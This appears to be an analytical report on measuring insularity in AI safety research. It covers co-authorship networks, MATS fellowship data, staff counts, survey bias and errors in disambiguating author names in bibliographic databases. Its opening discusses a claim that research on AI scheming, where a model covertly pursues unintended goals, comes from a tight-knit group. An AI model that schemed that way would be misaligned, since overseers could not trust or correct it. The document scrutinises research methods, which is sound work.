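In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) make a more specific claim about insularity in research on scheming, where an AI system covertly pursues goals its makers didn't intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers grew attached to their animals, relied on striking anecdotes and unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. They expect similar mistakes partly because most papers reporting scheming come from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a tight-knit community that thinks superhuman AI could arrive soon.

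They support this with no count or network analysis, and nobody seems to have published one by early December 2026. All twelve work within the field, at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that is a large employer of safety researchers.

A co-authorship network could test the claim if the papers were chosen carefully. Summerfield and colleagues picked their examples to illustrate weaknesses in the research, so using those would be circular. An analyst would need every study that looked for scheming, including those that found none. This work mostly appears as preprints and blog posts, so conference proceedings wouldn't be enough. As far as Summerfield and colleagues could tell, none of the primary studies they discuss had been through formal peer review.

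The claim that a few authors wrote most of the papers is also in tension with the claim that these authors work closely together, because the more often they write together, the fewer papers they cover. If there were 40 papers and ten leading authors with four papers each, the ten would appear on only 4 papers (10 per cent) if they always wrote as a team, and on all 40 if no two of them ever wrote together. If their names were distributed at random, at least one of them would appear on about 26 papers (65 per cent), and about 16 of the 45 possible pairs would share a paper.

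The analyst should report both the share of papers with at least one leading author and the share of pairs of leading authors who have written together. A null model that moves authors between papers, such as Chodrow's, shows what the second share would be by chance. New subjects are often the work of a few people, as alignment theory was in Kirchner and colleagues' data, so the first share should be compared with that of another young subject of similar size, such as attacks that make chatbots ignore their safeguards.

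Even a clear positive result would not establish groupthink. That would require comparing different teams' findings. If teams with no ties to the leading authors ran similar experiments and reported scheming about as often, the overlap would matter little. If they reported it far less often, Summerfield and colleagues would have a strong case.

The ape research gives some reason for optimism about small communities. Herbert Terrace, the psychologist who exposed its problems, was one of the enthusiasts and had raised a chimpanzee, Nim. He changed his mind after recording Nim's sessions and counting the signs. Better methods did more to correct the research than a change of personnel, and Summerfield and colleagues mostly recommend better methods for research on scheming too: control conditions, clear hypotheses and figures on how often a behaviour occurs.

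### How fellowships make ties

Fellowships create many of the connections that Transformer describes, and they are better documented than friendships. MATS is the best documented fellowship. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme. According to MATS, a language model screened out those who clearly fell short and graded the rest, and about 600 went on to apply to particular mentors. The mentors ranked their applicants, and MATS made about 120 offers.

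MATS fellows then worked for 12 weeks in Berkeley, in London or remotely, with a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. Mentors keep their jobs at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and METR, so a fellow with no previous contacts can form a tie to a frontier company in one summer. MATS has since moved to three programmes a year.

Fellows also meet people other than their mentors. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 replied. Of these, 63 per cent had met a research collaborator through the fellowship and 54 per cent a mentor or adviser. The median fellow from summer 2023 had met six potential collaborators. Someone who writes one paper with a mentor and another fellow has two ties in a co-authorship network, which omits their other contacts. In a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, 21 credited MATS with a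 reference from their mentor. Such a reference may decide where someone works for years, but co-authorship data don't record it either.

Fellows publish a good deal, but much of it would not enter a set of conference papers:

| MATS group | Published something | Published at a conference |
|---|---|---|
| Alumni survey, 2024 (72 people) | 68% | – |
| Extension programme, 2024 (36 fellows) | 75% | about 43% |
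| Alumni survey, 2025 (106 people with a known cohort) | 64% | 33% (leading conferences only) |

(The 2025 percentages are averages of the published figures for each cohort, weighted by the number of respondents. The extension is for fellows who stay on after the main programme, so they are a selected group.)

In both groups with conference figures, a little under half of the fellows who published had nothing at such a conference. The most common kind of publication in the 2024 survey was a LessWrong post. A network built from conference papers would leave out many of these fellows, and Roytburg and Miller's requirement that each author have at least two papers would exclude more.

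MATS reports that 80 per cent of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly on AI safety or security, and that 10 per cent have co-founded startups in the field. Apollo Research, one of the organisations that alumni started, now provides mentors for new fellows. This is an efficient way to grow a field quickly, but it also means that each generation learns from people who came through the same programme.

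It is unclear how many MATS fellows go to frontier companies, or whether most do. In the 2024 survey, 49 per cent were working or interning on alignment or control and 29 per cent were doing independent alignment research, but those categories don't separate companies from nonprofits. A table in the 2025 analysis puts between 50 and 100 per cent of each cohort in a column for frontier companies, and between 83 and 100 per cent at AI safety organisations. Both columns can't describe people's main employers unless most of those employers count as both, and the analysis doesn't define the frontier company column. The text beside the table gives a different range for safety organisations, 50 to 80 per cent or more.

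### Counting people instead of papers

Staff numbers offer a check on concentration that doesn't depend on authorship. A count from September 2025 lists 70 technical AI safety organisations, nearly all still active, with about 620 full-time-equivalent staff. The largest are the UK AI Security Institute with 50, Anthropic and Apart Research with 40 each, METR with 31, Google DeepMind with 30, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, with 29, while OpenAI has 15.

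The ten largest organisations employ about 48 per cent of the people counted, while the ten largest institutions in the Almanac account for about 8 per cent of its papers. Most of the difference arises because the count covers organisations and research groups known for safety work. A reader who does technical safety research at a university objected that it misses many people like him. Adding thousands of academics who work on robustness or fairness would bring the share down towards the Almanac's.

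Within the list, employment is fairly spread out. The Herfindahl index is about 0.03, equivalent to 30 organisations of equal size. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together have 14 per cent of the staff, and they appear on at most 10 per cent of conference safety papers. The similarity between these figures is less meaningful than it looks, because the company staff numbers are rough estimates from public information. Outsiders cannot easily tell how many people at a large company work on safety, or for how much of their time. If each of the three companies had three times as many safety staff than estimated, their combined share would be 32 per cent.

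An organisation's share of staff can differ widely from its share of papers. MATS has 20 staff on the list, about 3 per cent of the total, but led more papers than any other organisation in the conference count. Most of the authors were presumably fellows, who are not on its payroll.

The staff count also supports the earlier conclusion that the field grew mainly from outside. Technical safety staff roughly doubled in three years, from an estimated 300 in 2022, but safety papers at the three leading conferences doubled between 2024 and 2025 alone. The listed organisations would have had to become far more productive to account for that increase by themselves.

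### Who answers the questions

Career surveys mostly reach people whose careers went well. In the 2024 MATS survey, 78 per cent of the 72 alumni who responded were working on alignment, but they made up only 46 per cent of those eligible. The share among all eligible alumni could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the non-respondents were working on alignment, to 90 per cent, if all of them were. MATS later reported 80 per cent for a larger group, so the real figure is probably nearer the top of that range, but the survey can't establish this. MATS warns that its 2025 survey is heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni.

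Interviews have the same problem and smaller samples. Transformer quotes six researchers by name on how the field works. Several of them run safety organisations, so they are well placed to know, but people at the centre of a community are likely to see it as more tightly connected than people at its edge do. Interviewers who find each subject through the last one also end up with people who know each other, much as the Columbia students did when they looked up papers by prominent researchers. The questions can change too. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) revised them gradually over eleven months in response to feedback, so early and late answers are not strictly comparable.

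These samples can show that a kind of tie exists, such as a mentor's reference or a shared house, but they are poor for estimating how common it is. A better study would draw authors at random from the 2,328 conference safety papers and ask each to name the five people who most influenced their latest project. Comparing the answers with the bylines would show what proportion of working relationships a co-authorship network misses, and whether it misses more of them in the organised community than elsewhere.

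## Errors in names, affiliations and coverage

To compare bylines with interviews, staff lists or career records, an analyst must know which records belong to the same person. Network studies also require this, along with the right employer for each author and a reasonably complete set of papers. The data contain errors in all three, and some look just like the findings that network studies report.

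### How a program decides who is who

Author disambiguation means deciding which author records belong to the same person, where a record is one name on one paper. A program may mistakenly split one person into several, for instance because he signs some papers Daniel Smith and others D. J. Smith, or merge several people called Wei Wang into one.

Most programs work in three stages. They first group records with similar names, since comparing every record with every other would take too long. Within each group, they score pairs of records using further evidence, such as co-authors, employers and topics. They then cluster the records so that pairs with high scores end up as one author. Matches can contradict each other, which makes clustering difficult. If record 1 matches record 2, and record 2 matches record 3, but 1 and 3 don't match, the program has to either join all three or reject a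 match. If it joins them, a single wrong match can combine two people's long publication records into one.

Kim and Diesner (2015), in *Distortive Effects of Initial-Based Name Disambiguation on Measurements of Large-Scale Coauthorship Networks*, used a simple version of this method to prepare data for an experiment. Two records got 1 point for each co-author they shared by full name, or 0.3 if the co-author's name had only initials. They also got up to 1 point for overlapping words in the affiliation, 0.5 for a matching postcode and 1 for the same email name. Records with identical names needed more than 0.5 points to count as one person, and those with different versions of a name needed more than 0.75. Kim and Diesner checked borderline cases by hand.

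In the six-author example, C lists the company on papers 1 and 2. The two records share no co-authors, but the shared affiliation gives them a full point, so the program correctly treats C as one person. Suppose instead that C joined the university before writing paper 2. The two records would then have no co-author, affiliation or email in common, so they would score 0 and the program would count C as two people. Suppose also that A and E are both called Wei Wang. Their records would also score 0, but the program would be correct to keep them separate. The records of one person who changed jobs can therefore get the same score as those of two people who share a name, and a threshold low enough to merge C's records would also merge A's with E's.

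### How accurate the databases are

OpenAlex, the open database behind several studies in this field, uses a trained model to decide which papers belong to the same author. OpenAlex's *Disambiguation* lists six signals: names, co-authors, institutions, topics, citation patterns and ORCID identifiers. OpenAlex (2023) included pairs of different researchers with matching names in the training data to teach the model hard cases. OpenAlex promised a complete rewrite of the system by the end of March 2026, but its help pages still describe the July 2023 version and mention no successor.

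The latest test of OpenAlex is from October 2026. Porter (2026), in *What It Costs to Trust a Source*, compared OpenAlex and a rival database, Dimensions, with the publication records that 30 research institutions keep on their own staff:

| | OpenAlex | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers split across several identifiers | 35% | 20% |
| Attributed papers that the institution's records confirm | 50% | 70% |
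| Identifiers linked to more than 40 institutions | 137,947 | 4,166 |

An unconfirmed paper is not necessarily an error, because the institution may not have recorded it. The last row is more direct evidence of merging, since very few people have had 40 employers.

Porter works for the company that makes Dimensions and owns the software that holds the institutions' records. That software lets researchers search for their papers by Dimensions identifier but not OpenAlex identifier, which could favour Dimensions. Porter thinks the unconfirmed papers need a manual audit before anyone relies on the findings. The size of the gap between the two databases is therefore uncertain. But even half the splitting rate Porter measured for OpenAlex would be a serious problem for a study of who connects a field.

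New papers seem especially likely to end up under the wrong author profile. Porter examined papers that Dimensions had added to well-established profiles between October 2025 and September 2026. OpenAlex attributed only 79 per cent of them to the same researcher, and had put most of the others under identifiers created since November 2025. In the reverse comparison, Dimensions matched 96 per cent. A database with this weakness is poorly suited to studying AI safety, because so many of the field's papers are recent.

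Other tests give much lower error rates. *Scale-free collaboration networks* (2018) reports that disambiguation programs merged fewer than 2 per cent of authors with ORCID identifiers, and split slightly more. But these authors may be easier to identify than others, and a program can do better on a test set than in a database of several hundred million works. Many evaluations also combine merging and splitting errors in one score. Cappelli, Colavizza and Peroni (2026), in *A precision-driven evaluation protocol for author name disambiguation*, propose scoring them separately because they have different consequences, as they do in networks.

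DBLP, a computer science bibliography, uses a program and manual corrections to tell authors apart. In *Evaluating Author Name Disambiguation for Digital Libraries*, Kim (2018) found DBLP competitive with other systems overall but weak at distinguishing people with exactly the same name. When DBLP separates them, it adds a number to the name, as in Wei Wang 0001.

Semantic Scholar, a search engine from the Allen Institute for AI, groups records by surname and first initial. A trained classifier then scores pairs of records within each group, and another program clusters them, at least in the design its developers released in 2021. There seems to be no recent outside test of its accuracy, so the three databases can't be ranked by accuracy.

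### What an ORCID solves

An ORCID is a 16-digit identifier that a researcher registers and attaches to papers. If C changes jobs but gives the same ORCID on both papers, OpenAlex will normally put both papers in one profile, even if the printed names differ.

An ORCID is less useful for keeping people apart. According to OpenAlex's *ORCID*, many researchers have registered more than once, so two identifiers don't prove that there are two people, and the database can still merge two people with different ORCIDs.

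ORCIDs are also missing from most papers. In OpenAlex, about 4 in 10 authorships (one author on one paper) since 2023 have one, compared with 1 in 7 for 2020 to 2022 and 1 in 13 for the 2010s. An ORCID on a new paper doesn't automatically bring in the author's older papers, although OpenAlex moved some of them in a clean-up in September 2026. ORCIDs therefore help least with the early years of AI safety research, when many of its best-known authors changed employers.

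Some papers list the wrong ORCID for an author. Summers, in *ORCID assignment*, describes a paper by Abby King of the University of Haifa that carried the ORCID of a different Abby King, at Stanford. An analyst who relied on that ORCID would record a false link between Haifa and Stanford.

### One wrong record in a small network

Either kind of error can change the six-author network completely:

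| | Correct data | C split in two | A merged with E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Ties | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Largest component | 6 of 6 | 4 of 7 | 5 of 5 |
| Betweenness of C | 6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Betweenness of D | 6 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Betweenness of A and E | 0 | 0 | 2 (as one record) |

Splitting C cuts the network in two, with one C left among the company authors and the other linked only to D. Merging A with E creates a false link between the company and the university. This link provides an alternative to the real path through C and D, whose betweenness falls almost to zero. The merged author, who is not a real person, becomes the most central in the network.

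All three versions have seven ties, so a study can find almost the right number of ties and still get every result that depends on their arrangement wrong.

### What happens in real networks

Kim and Diesner measured these effects on 30,667 papers from 2012, in five fields and one general science journal. They compared their own careful matching with the cruder methods of many earlier studies, which treated authors as one person if they had the same surname and initials. The results for computer science, from 5,235 papers, are typical:

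| | Careful matching | Surname and all initials | Surname and first initial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 15,932 | 14,744 | 12,646 |
| Ties | 33,391 | 33,456 | 33,138 |
| Authors in the largest component | 10% | 37% | 47% |
| Average steps between connected authors | 11.7 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| True top ten by number of co-authors still in the top ten | – | 3 | 0 |

The number of ties changes by less than 1 per cent, as in the small example, but the largest component grows almost fivefold under the crudest method. In biology, the largest component's share rises from 0.7 to 49 per cent. Kim and Diesner did not measure betweenness, but they attribute the shorter paths to merged authors linking groups that have no real connection.

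Newman also identified people by their initials, so the giant components of 80 to 90 per cent in his networks may be too large. He assumed that the true number of authors lay between the count from first initials and the count from all initials, and that most of the resulting errors were a few per cent. But in all six of Kim and Diesner's datasets, the true number was higher than both counts.

These experiments overstate the risk for AI safety studies, because machine-learning papers nearly always print full names. They are a good guide to the direction of the errors that merging causes, but not to their size.

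*Resolving Author Name Homonymy to Improve Resolution of Structures in Co-author Networks* (2011) reports a similar effect from correcting an existing network of about 18,400 authors. Disambiguating the names reduced the giant component from 93.7 to 76.4 per cent of the network. The number of authors changed by only eight, so comparing author totals would not have revealed the problem.

Splitting looks less harmful in *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), which audited a network of transport researchers from OpenAlex. The audit calculated how many ties would reappear if every pair of identifiers with the same name were really one person. There were at most 123, or 0.15 per cent of the 83,035 ties in the network. This suggests that splitting removed few ties, but the six-author example shows that it can cut a network in two without removing any. The audit would also miss people who publish under different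 versions of their name.

### Chinese and Korean names

Errors affect some groups of authors more than others. Millions of people share the most common Chinese and Korean surnames, and spelling Chinese names in Latin letters makes many different names identical. In Kim and Diesner's computer science data, authors with Asian surnames made up 32 per cent of the total but 85 per cent of those whom the all-initials method had merged or split. Their error rate was about 35 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for everyone else. When the method used only first initials, the rates were 75 and 5 per cent. The Asian category also includes Indian, Japanese and Vietnamese names, with no separate figures for Chinese or Korean ones.

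Modern databases still combine different people into one author record. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* mentions an OpenAlex record for Xiaohong Chen with 19,030 publications, which would require one person to publish more than one paper a day for 40 years. *Significant errors in author information* (Augustyn, May 2026) reported that OpenAlex data listed Miaosen Pang as Marion Pang and apparently combined this author with a biomedical researcher.

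Direct comparisons between countries are less clear. *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (Zhao and Chen, 2025) covers 900 scholars each from China, the United States and Europe. OpenAlex had more than one identifier for 87 of the Chinese scholars and 54 of the Americans. In the commercial database Clarivate, 40 identifiers merged more than one Chinese scholar, compared with 5 for Americans and 171 for Europeans. Zhao and Chen don't explain the European figure, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that merging mainly affects Chinese scholars. They also deliberately included many ambiguous names, so the rates don't apply to researchers in general. And comparing countries is only a rough way to measure the effect of Chinese names, because many researchers in the United States have them.

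Co-authorship networks in AI safety probably misplace researchers with Chinese or Korean names more often than others. Merging people who share a name makes them look like one person who connects many groups. In the 2011 study, groups with Asian affiliations made up 43 per cent of the clusters before disambiguation and 19 per cent afterwards. Splitting one person into several hides people who do connect groups. Dropping ambiguous names is a poor solution because it would remove a large part of the field.

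### Why bridging authors are especially exposed

A few hundred errors make a list of the authors with the highest betweenness unreliable, because errors are much more likely to affect people on that list. The same number of errors can have little effect on an average over thousands of authors.

Merging readily creates false connectors. An author with one paper has a betweenness of zero, but if a program merges two such authors from different parts of the network, the new record links their co-authors and will usually have a positive score. Splitting mostly affects genuine connectors. Someone who stays in one laboratory keeps the same colleagues, employer and subject, so their papers are easy to match. But if someone moves from a university to a company and from fairness to interpretability, their earlier and later papers may have only the name in common. A network can therefore contain false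 bridges and lack real ones, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

This matters for *What holds AI safety together?*, whose main finding is that authors with several affiliations connect the field. If the students merged two people from different institutions, the resulting record would have several affiliations and probably a high betweenness, so it would look like an example of their finding. They don't describe how they matched names. Since they compiled the 200 papers by hand, they may have noticed obvious mistakes, and it would take many false records to produce the overall pattern. But the map shows the top 2 per cent of authors by betweenness in red, which is only about 36 people, and a single error could put a false name among them.

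Roytburg and Miller's network of safety and ethics researchers is more exposed to name errors because it is much larger and combines two sources. They took authors at language-processing conferences from the ACL Anthology and all others from DBLP. The Anthology file they used has plain names, while DBLP adds numbers to some names to separate people who share them. If they kept the numbers, Wei Wang 0001 at NeurIPS and Wei Wang at a language conference would count as different authors, even if they were the same person. If they removed the numbers, they would have merged people whom DBLP had separated. They don't say which they did or mention author names among the study's limitations.

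Leaving out authors with only one paper makes both errors worse. A researcher with one paper from each source could be split into two authors with one paper each, and both would be dropped. Two different researchers with one paper each could be merged into one author with two papers, who would be kept in the network. If those two were a random pair from the 16,126 authors whom Roytburg and Miller dropped, there would be a 40 per cent chance that one was a pure safety author and the other a pure ethics author. Merging them would create a false mixed author, and all the ties between the two fields run through mixed authors.

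Neither of the two AI safety network studies reports a check on author names. This is a good reason not to rely on claims about particular individuals or the top 1 per cent, though it doesn't make the studies' results wrong.

### Which employer counts

One affiliation can change a result even when every name is correct. Suppose D, in the six-author example, has a part-time job at the company and lists both employers. Coding D as a company author instead of a university author lowers assortativity from 0.71 to 0.30, because paper 3 now joins a company author to two university authors. An analyst would do better to split D equally between the two employers, or to report the results both ways, than to choose one employer as Strauss and colleagues do.

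When researchers change jobs, an institutional network needs the affiliation printed on each paper. OpenAlex stores this, but its author profiles also have a field for the last known institution, which is easy to use by mistake. Many profiles also list dozens of institutions where the author never worked, according to *OpenAlex* (2025).

Counting Google and DeepMind as one institution affects one of the main results on concentration. In Strauss and colleagues' data, which combine the two, citations are more concentrated than papers (a Herfindahl index of 0.17 against 0.13). Counting them separately would bring both figures to about 0.11 if each had half of the combined papers and citations, but the true split is unknown. Combining them makes sense for a study of who controls research, because Google has owned DeepMind since 2014. A study of who works with whom is more accurate if it separates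 them until 2023, when the two research groups merged.

A fellowship may also be missing from OpenAlex, which identifies institutions through ROR, a public register of research organisations. An OpenAlex developer told ROR (2023) that the database had stopped including institutions without a ROR entry. If a fellowship or small nonprofit has no entry, OpenAlex can't credit it with a paper, even when fellows name it there instead of their universities.

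Some papers list a company as their author. OpenAI, for example, signed its technical report on GPT-4 with the company's name. A paper with only that name on it adds no co-authorship ties, however many people did the work. If the company also signs papers alongside outside researchers, a program that doesn't distinguish companies from people will connect all of those researchers through it. OpenAlex creates a larger problem by giving the same identifier to every author it can't process, for instance because the name is missing or too long. Unless an analyst deletes this identifier, it will appear to be the best-connected researcher in the world.

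Affiliations can also disappear between versions of a database. Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, studied more than 13 million articles from large publishers and found that the share with affiliations was falling. He thought the main cause was publishers, especially Elsevier, not supplying them, although OpenAlex's move to a new system in November 2025 had also caused technical problems. In the same month, Iremonger (2025), in *Walden author IDs in works no longer match author IDs in authors*, found that only 30 per cent of the author identifiers attached to papers matched a profile, down from 98.9 per cent. OpenAlex has since restored institutions for about 20 million works, according to its *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026). Two analysts who ran the same program a few months apart could have got quite different institutional networks.

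### What the databases leave out

OpenAlex probably contained papers from Anthropic but didn't link them to the company, although Strauss and colleagues state that it contained none. Anthropic posts many of its papers on arXiv, the main preprint server, and Strauss and colleagues say that OpenAlex includes most arXiv papers. Preprint records often lack affiliations, which usually appear only in the paper itself, so a search by institution can miss these papers.

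Their data also lacked OpenAI's much-cited paper on training language models to follow instructions, probably for the same reason. The keyword filter can't have excluded it, because its title contains "language models", one of their search terms. They found a version under the title of OpenAI's announcement, but it had no citations.

The Anthropic gap may have closed, because OpenAlex has changed its system and restored many institutions, but nobody seems to have published a new check since early 2025. Anyone planning a new study could check by looking up a dozen known Anthropic papers and seeing which institutions are listed for them. If the papers are there without affiliations, these could be taken from the papers' first pages, without collecting everything again from the website.

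The absence of forum posts and reports on company websites is a more lasting gap. These posts and reports usually have no DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for articles, and are not in the repositories from which databases collect papers. Databases therefore miss a lot of AI safety research. In Kirchner and colleagues' collection, Alignment Forum posts outnumbered preprints by three to one.

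When a dataset omits company reports, companies look less insular than they are, as they do when they keep research secret. If the company in the six-author example had published paper 1 only on its own website, A and B would disappear from the data, and C's only remaining tie would be to D, at the university. Assortativity would fall from 0.71 to −0.14, and a company that does half of its work internally would appear to work only with outsiders.

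Other papers are counted more than once. A paper may have separate records for its preprint and conference versions, so its co-authorship ties are counted twice. OpenAlex tries to combine such records, but Zhao and Chen found duplicate titles for 391 of the 900 American scholars and 176 of the Chinese. They also compared OpenAlex's publication years for 463 papers with Clarivate's and found that 162 (35 per cent) differed. They blame OpenAlex, although some of the differences could come from preprints that appeared a year before the final version. Wrong years hardly matter in a network that pools a decade of papers, but they could matter a great deal in a comparison of 2024 with 2025.

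### Checks a study can run

The most valuable check is to compare by hand the papers recorded for each leading bridging author with a personal website or CV, and remove those by other people. Machine-learning researchers often also have a profile listing past employers and papers on OpenReview, which handles submissions for several large conferences. Roytburg and Miller's top 1 per cent contains about 46 people. If each had 15 papers and each paper took five minutes, as Porter assumes for a doubtful case, the work would take about eight days, which is little time for checking a claim that a study's abstract depends on.

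Checking the authors with the highest betweenness finds false bridges, but it misses real connectors whose papers a program has split between separate records, because they will no longer rank near the top. To find them, an analyst can list all pairs of records with the same or similar names in different parts of the network, and investigate the pairs that would gain the most betweenness if merged.

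Some errors can be found without outside information. Two authors of one paper can't be the same person, so an author record that appears twice on a paper almost always combines two people. Šamárek and Martinek discard this evidence by removing repeated authors from a paper before building their network, and it would be better to count them first. Records with implausibly many papers or employers are also worth checking. Porter sets aside identifiers with more than 40 institutions and then repeats the analysis with a limit of 20.

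Repeating the analysis with strict and loose name matching shows how much the results depend on these decisions. A loose rule could treat everyone with the same full name as one person, while a strict rule could also require a shared co-author, employer or email address. In the six-author example, the loose rule would merge A and E if they had the same name, and the strict rule would split C into two people after a change of jobs. An author who ranks near the top under both rules is much more likely to be a real connector. The true value may lie outside the range between the two results, as Newman's assumption about initials showed, so the strict rule should be stricter than seems reasonable.

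An analyst could also add errors deliberately, for instance by merging 1 per cent of the authors and recalculating the rankings a thousand times. The merged pairs should mostly have common names, since random pairs would understate the effect of errors that fall mainly on researchers with Chinese and Korean names.

Studies that use affiliations should at least report how many are missing for each year and type of organisation. Šamárek and Martinek profiled their data this way before building a network. They found that institutions were missing for 7.6 per cent of the works their university's papers cited, compared with the figure of about 60 per cent that they quote for OpenAlex as a whole. A general figure can therefore be badly wrong for a particular corpus.

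Coverage errors are the easiest to test for. The analyst takes the publication lists from the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and a few universities and nonprofits, draws 50 papers at random from each, and counts how many are in the corpus with the right affiliation. If the corpus has 45 of the 50 from Berkeley but 10 of the 50 from Anthropic, comparing the two isn't worthwhile until someone adds the missing papers.
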